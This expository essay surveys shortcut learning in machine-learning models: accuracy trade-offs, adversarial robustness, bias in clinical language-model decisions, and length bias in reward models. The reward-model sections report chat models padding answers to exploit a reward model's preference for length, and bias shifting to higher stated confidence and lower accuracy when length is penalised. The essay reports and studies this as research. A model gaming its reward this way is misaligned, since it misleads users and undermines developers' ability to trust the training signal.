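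In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023), Serrano and colleagues report that models can keep a bias towards particular words even after reweighting has reduced it in the training data. Developers therefore have to test the trained model, because they can't infer its behaviour from the statistics of the data.

### Several shortcuts at once

Real data usually contain more than one shortcut. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained image models on photographs whose background and watermark could each reveal the class. Models trained with both shortcuts did better on shifted tests than models trained with only the background shortcut, but worse than models trained with only the watermark. Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a weak shortcut, such as the watermark, could increase reliance on a stronger one. They did not test this by removing the watermark from a trained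 model, but Ravichander and colleagues' results show that reliance can shift this way in text models.

Knowing the shortcut doesn't guarantee a higher score. In Korakakis and colleagues' comparison, InterpoLated Learning beat group DRO and the product method without using that knowledge. Knowing the shortcut helps most when the training data contain few or no exceptions to it, because a developer can edit examples to create exceptions or describe the shortcut in a prompt. The developer can also check whether the trained model still uses the shortcut.

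Giving extra weight to the examples a first model gets wrong could in principle deal with several unknown shortcuts at once, but one shortcut can hide the exceptions to another. Suppose fake articles tend to be short and angry, and the first model uses both length and tone. It may correctly label a long, angry fake article because of its tone. The article is an exception to the length shortcut, but the method will not give it extra weight because the first model got it right.

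## What ignoring a predictive feature costs in accuracy

In Korakakis and colleagues' comparison, every targeted method lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI, by up to 1.1 points. Pal and Tople had speculated that such losses might be too large for practical use. The size of the loss depends mainly on how much information about the label the shortcut adds to the intended features.

### Why ignoring a feature can lower accuracy

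Let $u$ stand for the intended feature, $s$ for the shortcut and $y$ for the label. The most accurate rule possible picks the most probable label given both $u$ and $s$. A rule that ignores $s$ can only pick the most probable label given $u$. On data like the training data, their accuracies satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{u,s}\Big[\max_y P(y \mid u,s)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_y P(y \mid u)\Big]$$

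The left side can't be smaller, because a rule that receives $s$ doesn't have to use it. So forbidding a feature never raises the best achievable in-distribution accuracy, and may lower it.

Suppose that half of all news articles are fake, and that an article's claims predict the correct label 85% of the time while its length does so 90% of the time. Suppose also that the two predictions are independent given the label. They agree on 78% of articles, and are correct on 98% of those. On the other 22%, the prediction from length is correct 61% of the time, so the most accurate rule follows length whenever the two disagree. This rule gives the same answer as length alone on every article, so its accuracy is 90%. A classifier that ignores length and uses only the claims has an accuracy of 85%.

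Adding log-odds gives the same result. Matton and colleagues prove that, under this kind of independence, an ideally trained model's log-odds equal those of the best shortcut-ignoring model plus a constant that depends on the shortcut's value. Here length contributes $\ln(0.90/0.10) \approx 2.2$ and the claims contribute $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.7$, so the model's prediction follows length whenever the two disagree.

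| How often length points to the right label | Best rule for the training data | Rule that ignores length |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 90% | 85% |
| 50%, no correlation | 50% | 85% |
| 10%, correlation reversed | 10% | 85% |

In use, a classifier may meet a mixture of familiar and shifted articles. If a share $q$ comes from a setting where length is uninformative, the two rules tie when

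$$0.90(1-q) + 0.50q = 0.85$$

which gives $q = 12.5\%$. If the correlation reverses in the shifted setting, they already tie at 6.25%.

Ignoring a shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy when the intended feature determines the label, as it nearly does in natural language inference, because the shortcut then adds no information. Accuracy can also stay the same when the shortcut is too weak to change any decision. If the claims were right 95% of the time, the best rule would follow them with or without length, and it would score 95% either way. Without length, however, its probabilities would be less informative, and its average loss would rise from 0.12 to 0.20. Training therefore favors using length even when this doesn't improve accuracy.

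### What changes when training data are limited

This argument concerns the best possible rule, but a model trained on limited data may be far from it. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a feature can then increase error even if the feature adds no information. Their proof covers linear regression where the target and the spurious feature are both exact weighted sums of the intended features. There are fewer training examples than features, and training picks, from all the weights that fit the examples perfectly, those with the smallest sum of squares.

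In one of their examples, the target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$ and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. The only training example has $z = (1, 0, 0)$, so $y = 2$ and $s = 1$. Without $s$, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and the other features a weight of 0. With $s$, it gives $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 2. Since $s$ depends on all three features, this is equivalent to giving $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ the weights $(2, 2, -2)$.

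| New example | Correct value | Model without $s$ | Model with $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z = (1, 1, 0)$ | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| $z = (1, 0, 1)$ | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Removing $s$ makes predictions worse for examples like the one in the top row and better for those like the one in the bottom row. Whether it helps overall depends on which kind is more common in the test data. The correlation between $s$ and the target isn't enough to determine this. Khani and Liang prove that removing $s$ can raise or lower the error even if $s$ and the target are independent in both the training and the test data.

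A classifier of toxic Wikipedia comments, trained on only 500 labelled examples, showed a similar pattern. Replacing 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "male", with a placeholder lowered its average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. But accuracy on non-toxic comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, and accuracy on toxic ones containing it fell by 40. When the researchers swapped each comment's identity term for whichever one misled the original classifier most, that classifier's accuracy fell to 74.9%, while the classifier given placeholders stayed at 89.0%.

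More data can reduce the accuracy lost by removing a spurious feature. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the accuracy gap between the models with and without the feature shrank as the training set grew. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the model with the spurious feature to label extra examples, then trained a model without that feature on both the real labels and the new ones. The task was to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature was earrings. Removing it lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%, and the extra training raised it to 83.2%.

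In the linear theory, the retrained model makes exactly the same predictions as the model that labelled the data, because it learns to reconstruct the spurious feature from the others. It would therefore repeat the mistake in the bottom row of the table. Results on the photographs were better than the theory predicts. Accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick was 33.3% with the spurious feature, 59.1% without it, and still 58.7% after retraining.

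### The separate cost of resisting small changes

Making a model resist adversarial perturbations can also reduce its accuracy, for a different reason. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a constructed task with one strong feature and many faint ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the $d$ faint features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of $+\eta$ or $-\eta$, depending on the label.

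With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single faint feature predicts the label correctly only about 51% of the time, but the average of all of them does so more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 moves the average of the faint features to the wrong side of zero, so a classifier that uses them scores below 1%. The shift is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without an attack.

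No rule can achieve both high scores. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy errs on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must side with the faint features against the strong one in at least four-fifths of those cases. The attacker can create the same conflict on the other 95% of inputs, where the strong feature is right, and the classifier will then usually side with the wrong features. Its accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's ordinary error is at most $\delta$, then

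$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

This limit comes from the task itself, so more data doesn't remove it. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on handwritten digits, but lowered it when there were more.

The proof doesn't depend on which features the designers intended, so the strong feature could be a shortcut, such as an article's length. A loss of accuracy after adversarial training is therefore no evidence that the model has stopped using unintended features.

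Recent experiments also suggest treating these accuracy losses separately. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, compared seven ways of fine-tuning image models on six datasets. Greater robustness to adversarial perturbations consistently came with lower accuracy, whereas robustness to data from a different distribution closely followed accuracy. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) tested corrections meant to make language models less sensitive to rewording that preserves the meaning. The corrections often lowered performance on unaltered text, although for some models and tasks there were settings that improved both this performance and robustness to rewording.

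### Measured losses in BERT

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, measured how much accuracy BERT loses when it relies less on known shortcuts. They tested it on NLI, paraphrase detection, and checking claims against evidence from the FEVER dataset. For each task they compared ordinary training with Clark and colleagues' product of a main model and a shortcut-only model, the version of that product with a learned weight, and a new method, confidence regularisation.

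The table shows average accuracy. MNLI-hard contains the MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, and FEVER-Symmetric contains claims whose wording doesn't give away the label. The last two columns cover only the QQP question pairs that mean the same thing and the PAWS pairs that don't, respectively.

| Training | MNLI | MNLI-hard | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP, same meaning | PAWS, different meaning |
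|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 76.8 | 85.8 | 57.9 | 88.4 | 9.8 |
| Product | 83.5 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 61.7 | 80.8 | 49.9 |
| Product with learned weight | 80.5 | 79.2 | 83.1 | 60.4 | 77.5 | 51.7 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.6 | 78.3 | 86.4 | 60.5 | 85.0 | 19.8 |

The two older methods lost between 0.8 and 3.8 points on MNLI and FEVER, and up to 10.9 points on paraphrases in QQP. Utama and colleagues explain that the product method leaves little training signal from examples that the shortcut can solve, which in effect shrinks the training set.

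Confidence regularisation keeps those examples but makes their labels less certain. It starts with an ordinary BERT model, the teacher, which gives label $j$ a probability of $\hat{p}_j$. A shortcut-only model gives the correct label a probability of $\beta$. The method then rescales the teacher's probabilities:

$$S(\hat{p}, \beta)_j = \frac{\hat{p}_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k \hat{p}_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

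A new BERT model learns to reproduce the rescaled probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives "entailment" 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The new target for "entailment" is 0.87 if the shortcut hardly helps predict the label ($\beta = 0.1$), but only 0.47 if the shortcut predicts it well ($\beta = 0.8$). "Entailment" is still the most probable label, so the new model can learn from the example, but it isn't trained to become confident because of the shortcut.

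This method removed the loss on MNLI. When it targeted word overlap, accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, almost the same as the product's 69.2%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.3%. Much of the loss under the older methods was therefore avoidable. Part of the benefit came simply from learning from a teacher, because doing so without rescaling raised accuracy to 64.4% on HANS and 84.6% on MNLI.

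Confidence regularisation was less successful on paraphrases. It lost only 3.4 points on QQP pairs with the same meaning, but it still got about 80% of the PAWS pairs with different meanings wrong. It kept more of its in-distribution accuracy than the product method partly because it still relied more on the shortcut. Word overlap alone predicts the correct label for almost 80% of the QQP training examples, and in 53% of them the shortcut-only model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8, compared with 12% in MNLI. After rescaling, most of the QQP targets give the two labels nearly equal probability, so the new model has little to learn from. Adding 2,500 PAWS examples to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining PAWS pairs to 77.1% with confidence regularisation and 71.6% with ordinary training.

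### Measured losses in larger models

Matton and colleagues provide the clearest measurements on larger language models. They also tested their fine-tuned models on data where the shortcut still predicted the correct answer. The shortcut was a stated opinion in the maths task and a person's gender in the occupation task. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Link between shortcut and label in the test | Maths, skewed training | Maths, balanced training | Occupation, skewed training | Occupation, balanced training |
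|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in skewed training | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| None | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Reversed | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

As long as the correlation held, balanced training lowered accuracy by 0.18 on maths but by less than 0.04 on occupations. This fits the theory. A biography usually contains enough about a person's work to identify the occupation, so gender adds little information. The models were much worse at judging the maths, so the opinion added a lot. The accuracy lost by ignoring a shortcut therefore depends on how well the model can do the intended task, and it should shrink as models improve.

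*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in two models that answer questions about images. Fine-tuning them on more kinds of misleading correlation raised accuracy on images with correlations they had not seen in training but lowered it on ordinary images. This drop may have occurred because the models had been using shortcuts on ordinary images, although training on an unusual mix of images could also have caused it.

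Some developers try to avoid choosing between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on data that have changed. *CURE* (2025) describes an adjustable method that uses shortcuts when new data resemble the training data and suppresses them when the data may have changed. This could avoid losing accuracy on familiar data, but only if the user can tell which kind of data the model is receiving.

### Whether balanced data remove useful knowledge

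Balancing the data can also remove correlations that a model should learn. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing away every spurious correlation would eventually remove all the useful ones too. Balancing single words is not enough, because models can learn pairs of words instead, such as "very good". But balancing pairs can leave nothing to learn. In Eisenstein's four phrases, no single word reveals the sentiment, but each pair does. Balancing the pairs would mean adding "is great" with a negative label and "isn't great" with a positive one, and then the pairs would not reveal the sentiment either. The same happens in any dataset if the balancing covers combinations of words as long as the longest text.

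Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that a model needs default assumptions because most texts leave much of their context unstated. When asked who the president of the United States is, people normally assume the question is about the present. The answer would be different for 2019 or for a television series, so the link between the question and the current president's name doesn't always hold. Similarly, people are usually happy to receive a gift, but not always. A model trained on data that cancelled out such defaults would do worse whenever the context was missing.

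This is a strong objection to removing every correlation, but not to removing selected ones. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing can improve generalisation, and they make an exception for social biases, where they want to discourage models from using a default. A developer who follows Eisenstein's advice would balance only cues like "pizza", which can change without changing the sentiment, and would leave "delicious" as informative as before.

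Schwartz and Stanovsky also suggest letting models decline to answer or ask for more information. They gave a RoBERTa model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't say whether the writer liked the film. The model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, probably because of "great" and "surprise". A weak cue is better than none when a model has to pick a label, but a model that can decline can ignore the cue without necessarily making an error.

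### Real and apparent costs

A drop in test accuracy after training against a shortcut is a real loss only if the model would also do worse in use. That depends partly on where the correlation came from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those created by data collection. Waterbirds appear near water more often than landbirds do, so a model that ignores the background loses useful evidence wherever that holds. The link between negation and contradiction in MNLI came largely from the way paid workers wrote the hypotheses. A model that stops using it loses accuracy on MNLI's test set, but won't necessarily do worse on text that people wrote for other purposes.

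Wrong labels can also make the loss in accuracy look larger than it is. Khani and Liang found that annotators had marked the comment "username is gay" as toxic. A classifier that ignores identity terms may label this comment harmless, and the test will count that as an error. Other results may understate the loss. When Sun and Troitskii removed part of a fine-tuning update, accuracy fell by less than two points, but they considered only settings that met this limit. They also measured accuracy on group-balanced data, where the shortcut is less useful than in ordinary data, so the in-distribution loss may be larger.

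Poor tuning can also make the loss of accuracy look larger than it is. Utama and colleagues could not tune the settings of the product with a learned weight, because most of the shifted tests came without separate data for doing so. They used the default setting, and a tuned version might lose less than the 3.8 points they measured on MNLI. Matton and colleagues' balanced models scored 0.79 on the maths test with the familiar correlation when trained to predict only the label, but 0.71 when also trained to predict the words of the input. Comparing the skewed models with the balanced models that scored 0.71 would raise the apparent loss from 0.18 to 0.25.

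A method may also suppress intended features along with the shortcut, as Hong and colleagues found with some penalties on a model's weights. This is a particular risk in language, where Joshi and colleagues argue that features the label partly depends on, such as "not", are more common than purely irrelevant ones. The resulting errors come from the method, not from ignoring the shortcut.

A test in which the shortcut is uninformative can help separate the accuracy lost by ignoring the shortcut from the accuracy lost for other reasons. Suppose that training a news classifier to ignore length lowers its accuracy from 90% to 80% on familiar data. If a well-trained model whose training data lacked the correlation scores 85% when length is uninformative, then ignoring length should lower accuracy by only five points. If the new classifier also scores 80% on that test, the other five points come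 from poor training or from lost intended features, and a better method might recover them.

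## The case for models that ignore unintended features

Training a model to ignore a predictive feature often costs some accuracy on familiar data, so a developer needs a reason to do it. The argument for doing it has five premises:

1. In use, the link between an unintended feature and the label changes, either because conditions drift or because people can alter the feature at will.
2. A model that relies on the feature then makes errors that in-distribution tests do not show.
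3. Those errors are systematic and fall on particular groups or kinds of input.
4. They matter more than the accuracy given up by ignoring the feature.
5. Training can reduce the model's reliance on the feature.

If all five are true of a feature, developers should train their models to ignore it. Whether they are true depends on the feature and on how people use the model.

### Correlations that change and correlations that last

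Pal and Tople support the first premise by answering the objection that a classifier may be right to use "Wikileaks" if the word really is more common in fake news. They accept this as long as new articles use words in the same way as the training articles, but point out that writers choose their own words. Someone who wants to get a fake story past a filter can query the filter like any other user, then reword or lengthen the story until it passes. Correlations can also change without an attacker. In Haroon's Urdu collection, the fake articles were the longer ones, so a rule learned from McIntire's articles that treats longer articles as real would be wrong there.

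However, many correlations are stable and worth using. Waterbirds will keep appearing mostly near water, so the background of a photograph can be a reliable feature even if it is unintended. The first premise is most plausible when someone gains by altering the feature, or when the correlation came from how people collected the data.

### Errors that ordinary tests miss

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with physicians on three decisions about a patient: whether to manage the problem at home, whether to see a clinician, and whether to order a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians. On unaltered cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and physicians 90.5%. The researchers then had the cases rewritten to change or remove the patient's gender, or to make the patient sound more emotional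 or less certain. Emotional or colloquial wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points, a drop that its results on the unaltered cases gave no reason to expect.

Some rewrites may have changed medically relevant details, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. Averaged over the four kinds of rewriting, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. Physicians gained 0.8, but that comparison favours them because the researchers selected cases where the physicians were consistent.

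Monitoring a model and retraining it when it starts to fail may be cheaper than training it to ignore unintended features, and it works well when the correct answers arrive quickly, as they do for a spam filter whose users report mistakes. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests that many safety gaps may shrink if developers build in healthcare-specific fine-tuning and real-time feedback early, although this is a prediction rather than a test result. Monitoring works less well in triage, because a patient sent for an unnecessary appointment may never find out that it was unnecessary. Retraining also can't undo earlier errors, and the new data may contain other shortcuts.

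### Which patients the errors affect

In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used language models to detect drug use from the social history in hospital notes. Among patients with no recorded drug use, Llama 3.1 70B wrongly flagged it for 66.2% of those who drank alcohol and 28.8% of those who did not. Among the drinkers, the error rate was 71.2% for men and 53.7% for women. Such errors could stigmatise patients and affect how clinicians treat them.

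Deleting the mentions of alcohol lowered the error rate among drinkers from 66.2% to 55.2%, so the mentions account for about 11 points of the 37-point gap. The rest may come from other differences between the notes, such as references to smoking.

The errors can also affect other groups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different social descriptions. The models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients.

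In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. The prompt stated the patient's gender, and changing only that word changed the answer in 25.1% of cases. The rate ranged from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension. Gout is more common in men and gallstones in women, yet these two diseases had the lowest rates, so the model's use of real differences in prevalence doesn't explain the pattern.

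The figures probably overstate the model's reliance on gender. The summary stayed the same, so the gender in the prompt may have contradicted a "he" or "she" in the text. The researchers also did not report how often an equally small but neutral edit changes the answer, and a generally unstable model would change some answers after any edit.

The third premise does not by itself justify removing a feature, because removal can also harm particular groups. When Khani and Liang hid identity terms from a toxicity classifier, for example, it missed far more toxic comments containing "gay". The direction of a bias can also differ between models. In the drug-use study, Qwen-72B made more errors about women who drank (68.3%) than about men who drank (60.6%). A developer therefore has to measure errors in each group before and after removing the feature.

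### Length preference in reward models

How often the correlation fails partly determines whether these errors matter more than the lost accuracy. In the earlier invented example, ignoring length is better once length is uninformative for 12.5% of articles, if all errors are equally bad. The threshold is lower when errors caused by the shortcut do more harm than others.

Reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training, can be used to test the fourth premise. They can learn to favour long answers because people often choose more detailed ones, and the chat model may then learn to pad its answers. The first premise is especially plausible here because training itself alters the feature.

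*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a wordy correct answer (477 words). A reward model that judges correctness should prefer the concise and wordy correct answers to the incorrect one equally often, but the two rates differed significantly for all five models. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured wordy answers, while several newer models, trained on data chosen to prevent this, penalised wordy answers so much that they sometimes preferred the shorter, incorrect answer.

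Fein and colleagues then removed the length signal from inside the models. They averaged the internal values for wordy and for concise correct answers and took the difference between the averages, scaled to length one, as a direction $p$. For each new answer with internal values $h$, they subtracted the part that lay along this direction:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

This reduced the preference in both kinds of model. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each maths problem, their average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The fourth premise therefore looks sound for maths, where an answer's length doesn't affect whether it is correct.

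For open-ended questions, length may be part of what people want. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that a request for a simple explanation calls for more detail than a narrow factual question. Their reward model gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a quality score $q$ and a length score $l$, and a third component, $a$, decides from the question how much length should count:

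$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + a(x)\,l(x,y)$$

The table compares this model with an ordinary one and with two methods that suppress length for every question. "Length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" are Bu and colleagues' names for two subsets of the data.

| Reward model | Agreement with people's choices | Errors, length-sensitive pairs | Errors, length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
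| Balanced training data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Separate length score, discarded | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Length weighted by question | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Suppressing length everywhere reduced errors on one subset and more than doubled them on the other. Weighting length by question gave the best overall agreement, but it beat the ordinary model by only one point, and the table gives no margin of error. Bu and colleagues formed the subsets by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, so the table doesn't establish which questions really call for length.

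The same problem arises with other features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models' preference for lists mostly matched people's. Training the models against lists made them disagree with people slightly more often, in 17.3% of comparisons instead of 12.6%. Training them against vague answers, where they had disagreed with people more than half the time, reduced disagreement by 22.8 percentage points. Training a model to ignore a feature is more likely to help when the model favors that feature more than people do.

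### Whether training can reduce the reliance

The targeted methods described earlier and the clinical evidence both support the fifth premise. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on hospital notes reduced its rate of false reports of drug use from 73.1% to 32.4% for drinkers and from 37.4% to 12.2% for non-drinkers. Drinkers were still more than twice as likely to be falsely reported as using drugs.

Nobody can list every unintended feature, and a model trained to ignore one may rely more on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed this kind of change when they trained a chat model with 3 billion parameters and subtracted up to 8 points from its reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. The largest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of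 factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when they trained the model without the penalty.

The penalty clearly caused these changes, but the experiment may not be typical. Its reward model was one of the newer ones that, according to Fein and colleagues, already penalised wordy answers too much. The added penalty may have overcorrected, which a better estimate of the original bias could have avoided.

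Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction of a reward model from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because the outcome depends on the answers the chat model gives after training, which the fixed set may not resemble. A developer therefore has to use the corrected reward model to train the chat model or select its answers, then measure length, confidence and flattery in the results. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 30 published corrections and found that none had enough reported evidence to confirm success.

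Developers might not need special training to prevent shortcuts if larger or reasoning models stop using them on their own, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Asking Llama 3.1 70B to reason step by step cut false reports of drug use among drinkers from 66.2% to 33.8%, but the rate among non-drinkers with the same prompt was only 6.8%. DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, lost more accuracy than any other model when Gourabathina and colleagues rewrote the triage cases. Grok 4.7, the reasoning model in the noun-deletion tests, also did better where cues were present. The clinical studies did not test the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

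### Three positions

The most demanding position is that models should not rely on unintended features at all. Pal and Tople hold this position for classifiers that people may try to deceive, since an attacker can exploit any feature the developer overlooked. Gardner and colleagues give it a theoretical basis by treating every correlation between a single simple feature and the label as spurious. But Bu and colleagues show that removing a feature everywhere can discard useful information, and developers cannot test for features nobody has thought of.

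A second position is that training should stop a model relying on an unintended feature only where the feature's correlation with the label is expected to change. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tests invariant risk minimisation, a method based on this idea. The method divides the training data into environments, such as different years or publishers, and favours features whose relationship to the label is the same in all of them. Suppose that length predicts a news article's label 94% of the time in one year and 70% in another, while the article's claims predict it 85% of the time in both. If the two predictions are independent given the label, the ideal weight on length (in log-odds) is 2.8 in the first year and 0.8 in the second, while the ideal weight on the claims is 1.7 in both. The method penalises using length because its ideal weight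 differs between the years.

Grunenwald and colleagues report that the method rejected shortcuts even when the environments differed little, but that its penalty needs careful adjustment to preserve meaningful features. The method also can't identify a correlation that has held in every environment so far but will break later. Bu and colleagues take a related position, reducing the influence of length only for questions where they think it is inappropriate.

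The third position is to keep the shortcut and control where the model is used. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* comes close to this by emphasising feedback during use. Schwartz and Stanovsky also come close, as they would keep useful default assumptions and let models decline to answer. The position is reasonable if the operator can recognise unfamiliar inputs and send them to a person.

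A variant leaves the model unchanged but corrects its answers. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* compares how strongly a model favours "Yes" or "No" in an early layer and in the last one. If the preference grows, the method reinforces it. If the layers agree on "Yes" but the preference hardly grows, it pushes towards "No". If the layers disagree, it does nothing. This fixed 17.7% of the wrong answers about diseases and made 1.3% of the correct ones wrong, without anyone identifying the shortcut. But changing the gender word still changed 21.5% of the answers, compared with 25.1% before, so this correction is no substitute for a model that ignores gender.

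### Where the argument succeeds

The argument is strongest for content filters and reward models. People can reword their text to get past a filter, and training a language model with a reward model changes the answers being scored. Developers of both have good reason to make them rely less on features that are easy to alter, provided they check what the models use instead. For reward models, this means removing the preference for padding without penalizing long answers to questions that need them.

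The argument also holds for clinical decisions when the feature is irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as a patient's tone or, for many diseases, gender. A model that relies on such a feature can make errors that harm particular patients, and nobody may notice them in time to retrain it. The argument does not justify ignoring gender or any other characteristic when it is medical evidence.

The argument fails where the correlation is stable, the operator controls the inputs and mistakes come to light quickly. A wildlife camera at a fixed site can reasonably use the background to help identify birds, as long as someone checks its results and the camera stays in the same habitat. The argument also doesn't justify deploying a model that can't do the task without the shortcut. If a fake-news classifier is little better than guessing once it ignores length, the developer needs better evidence about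 the articles' claims, such as a way to check them against other sources.
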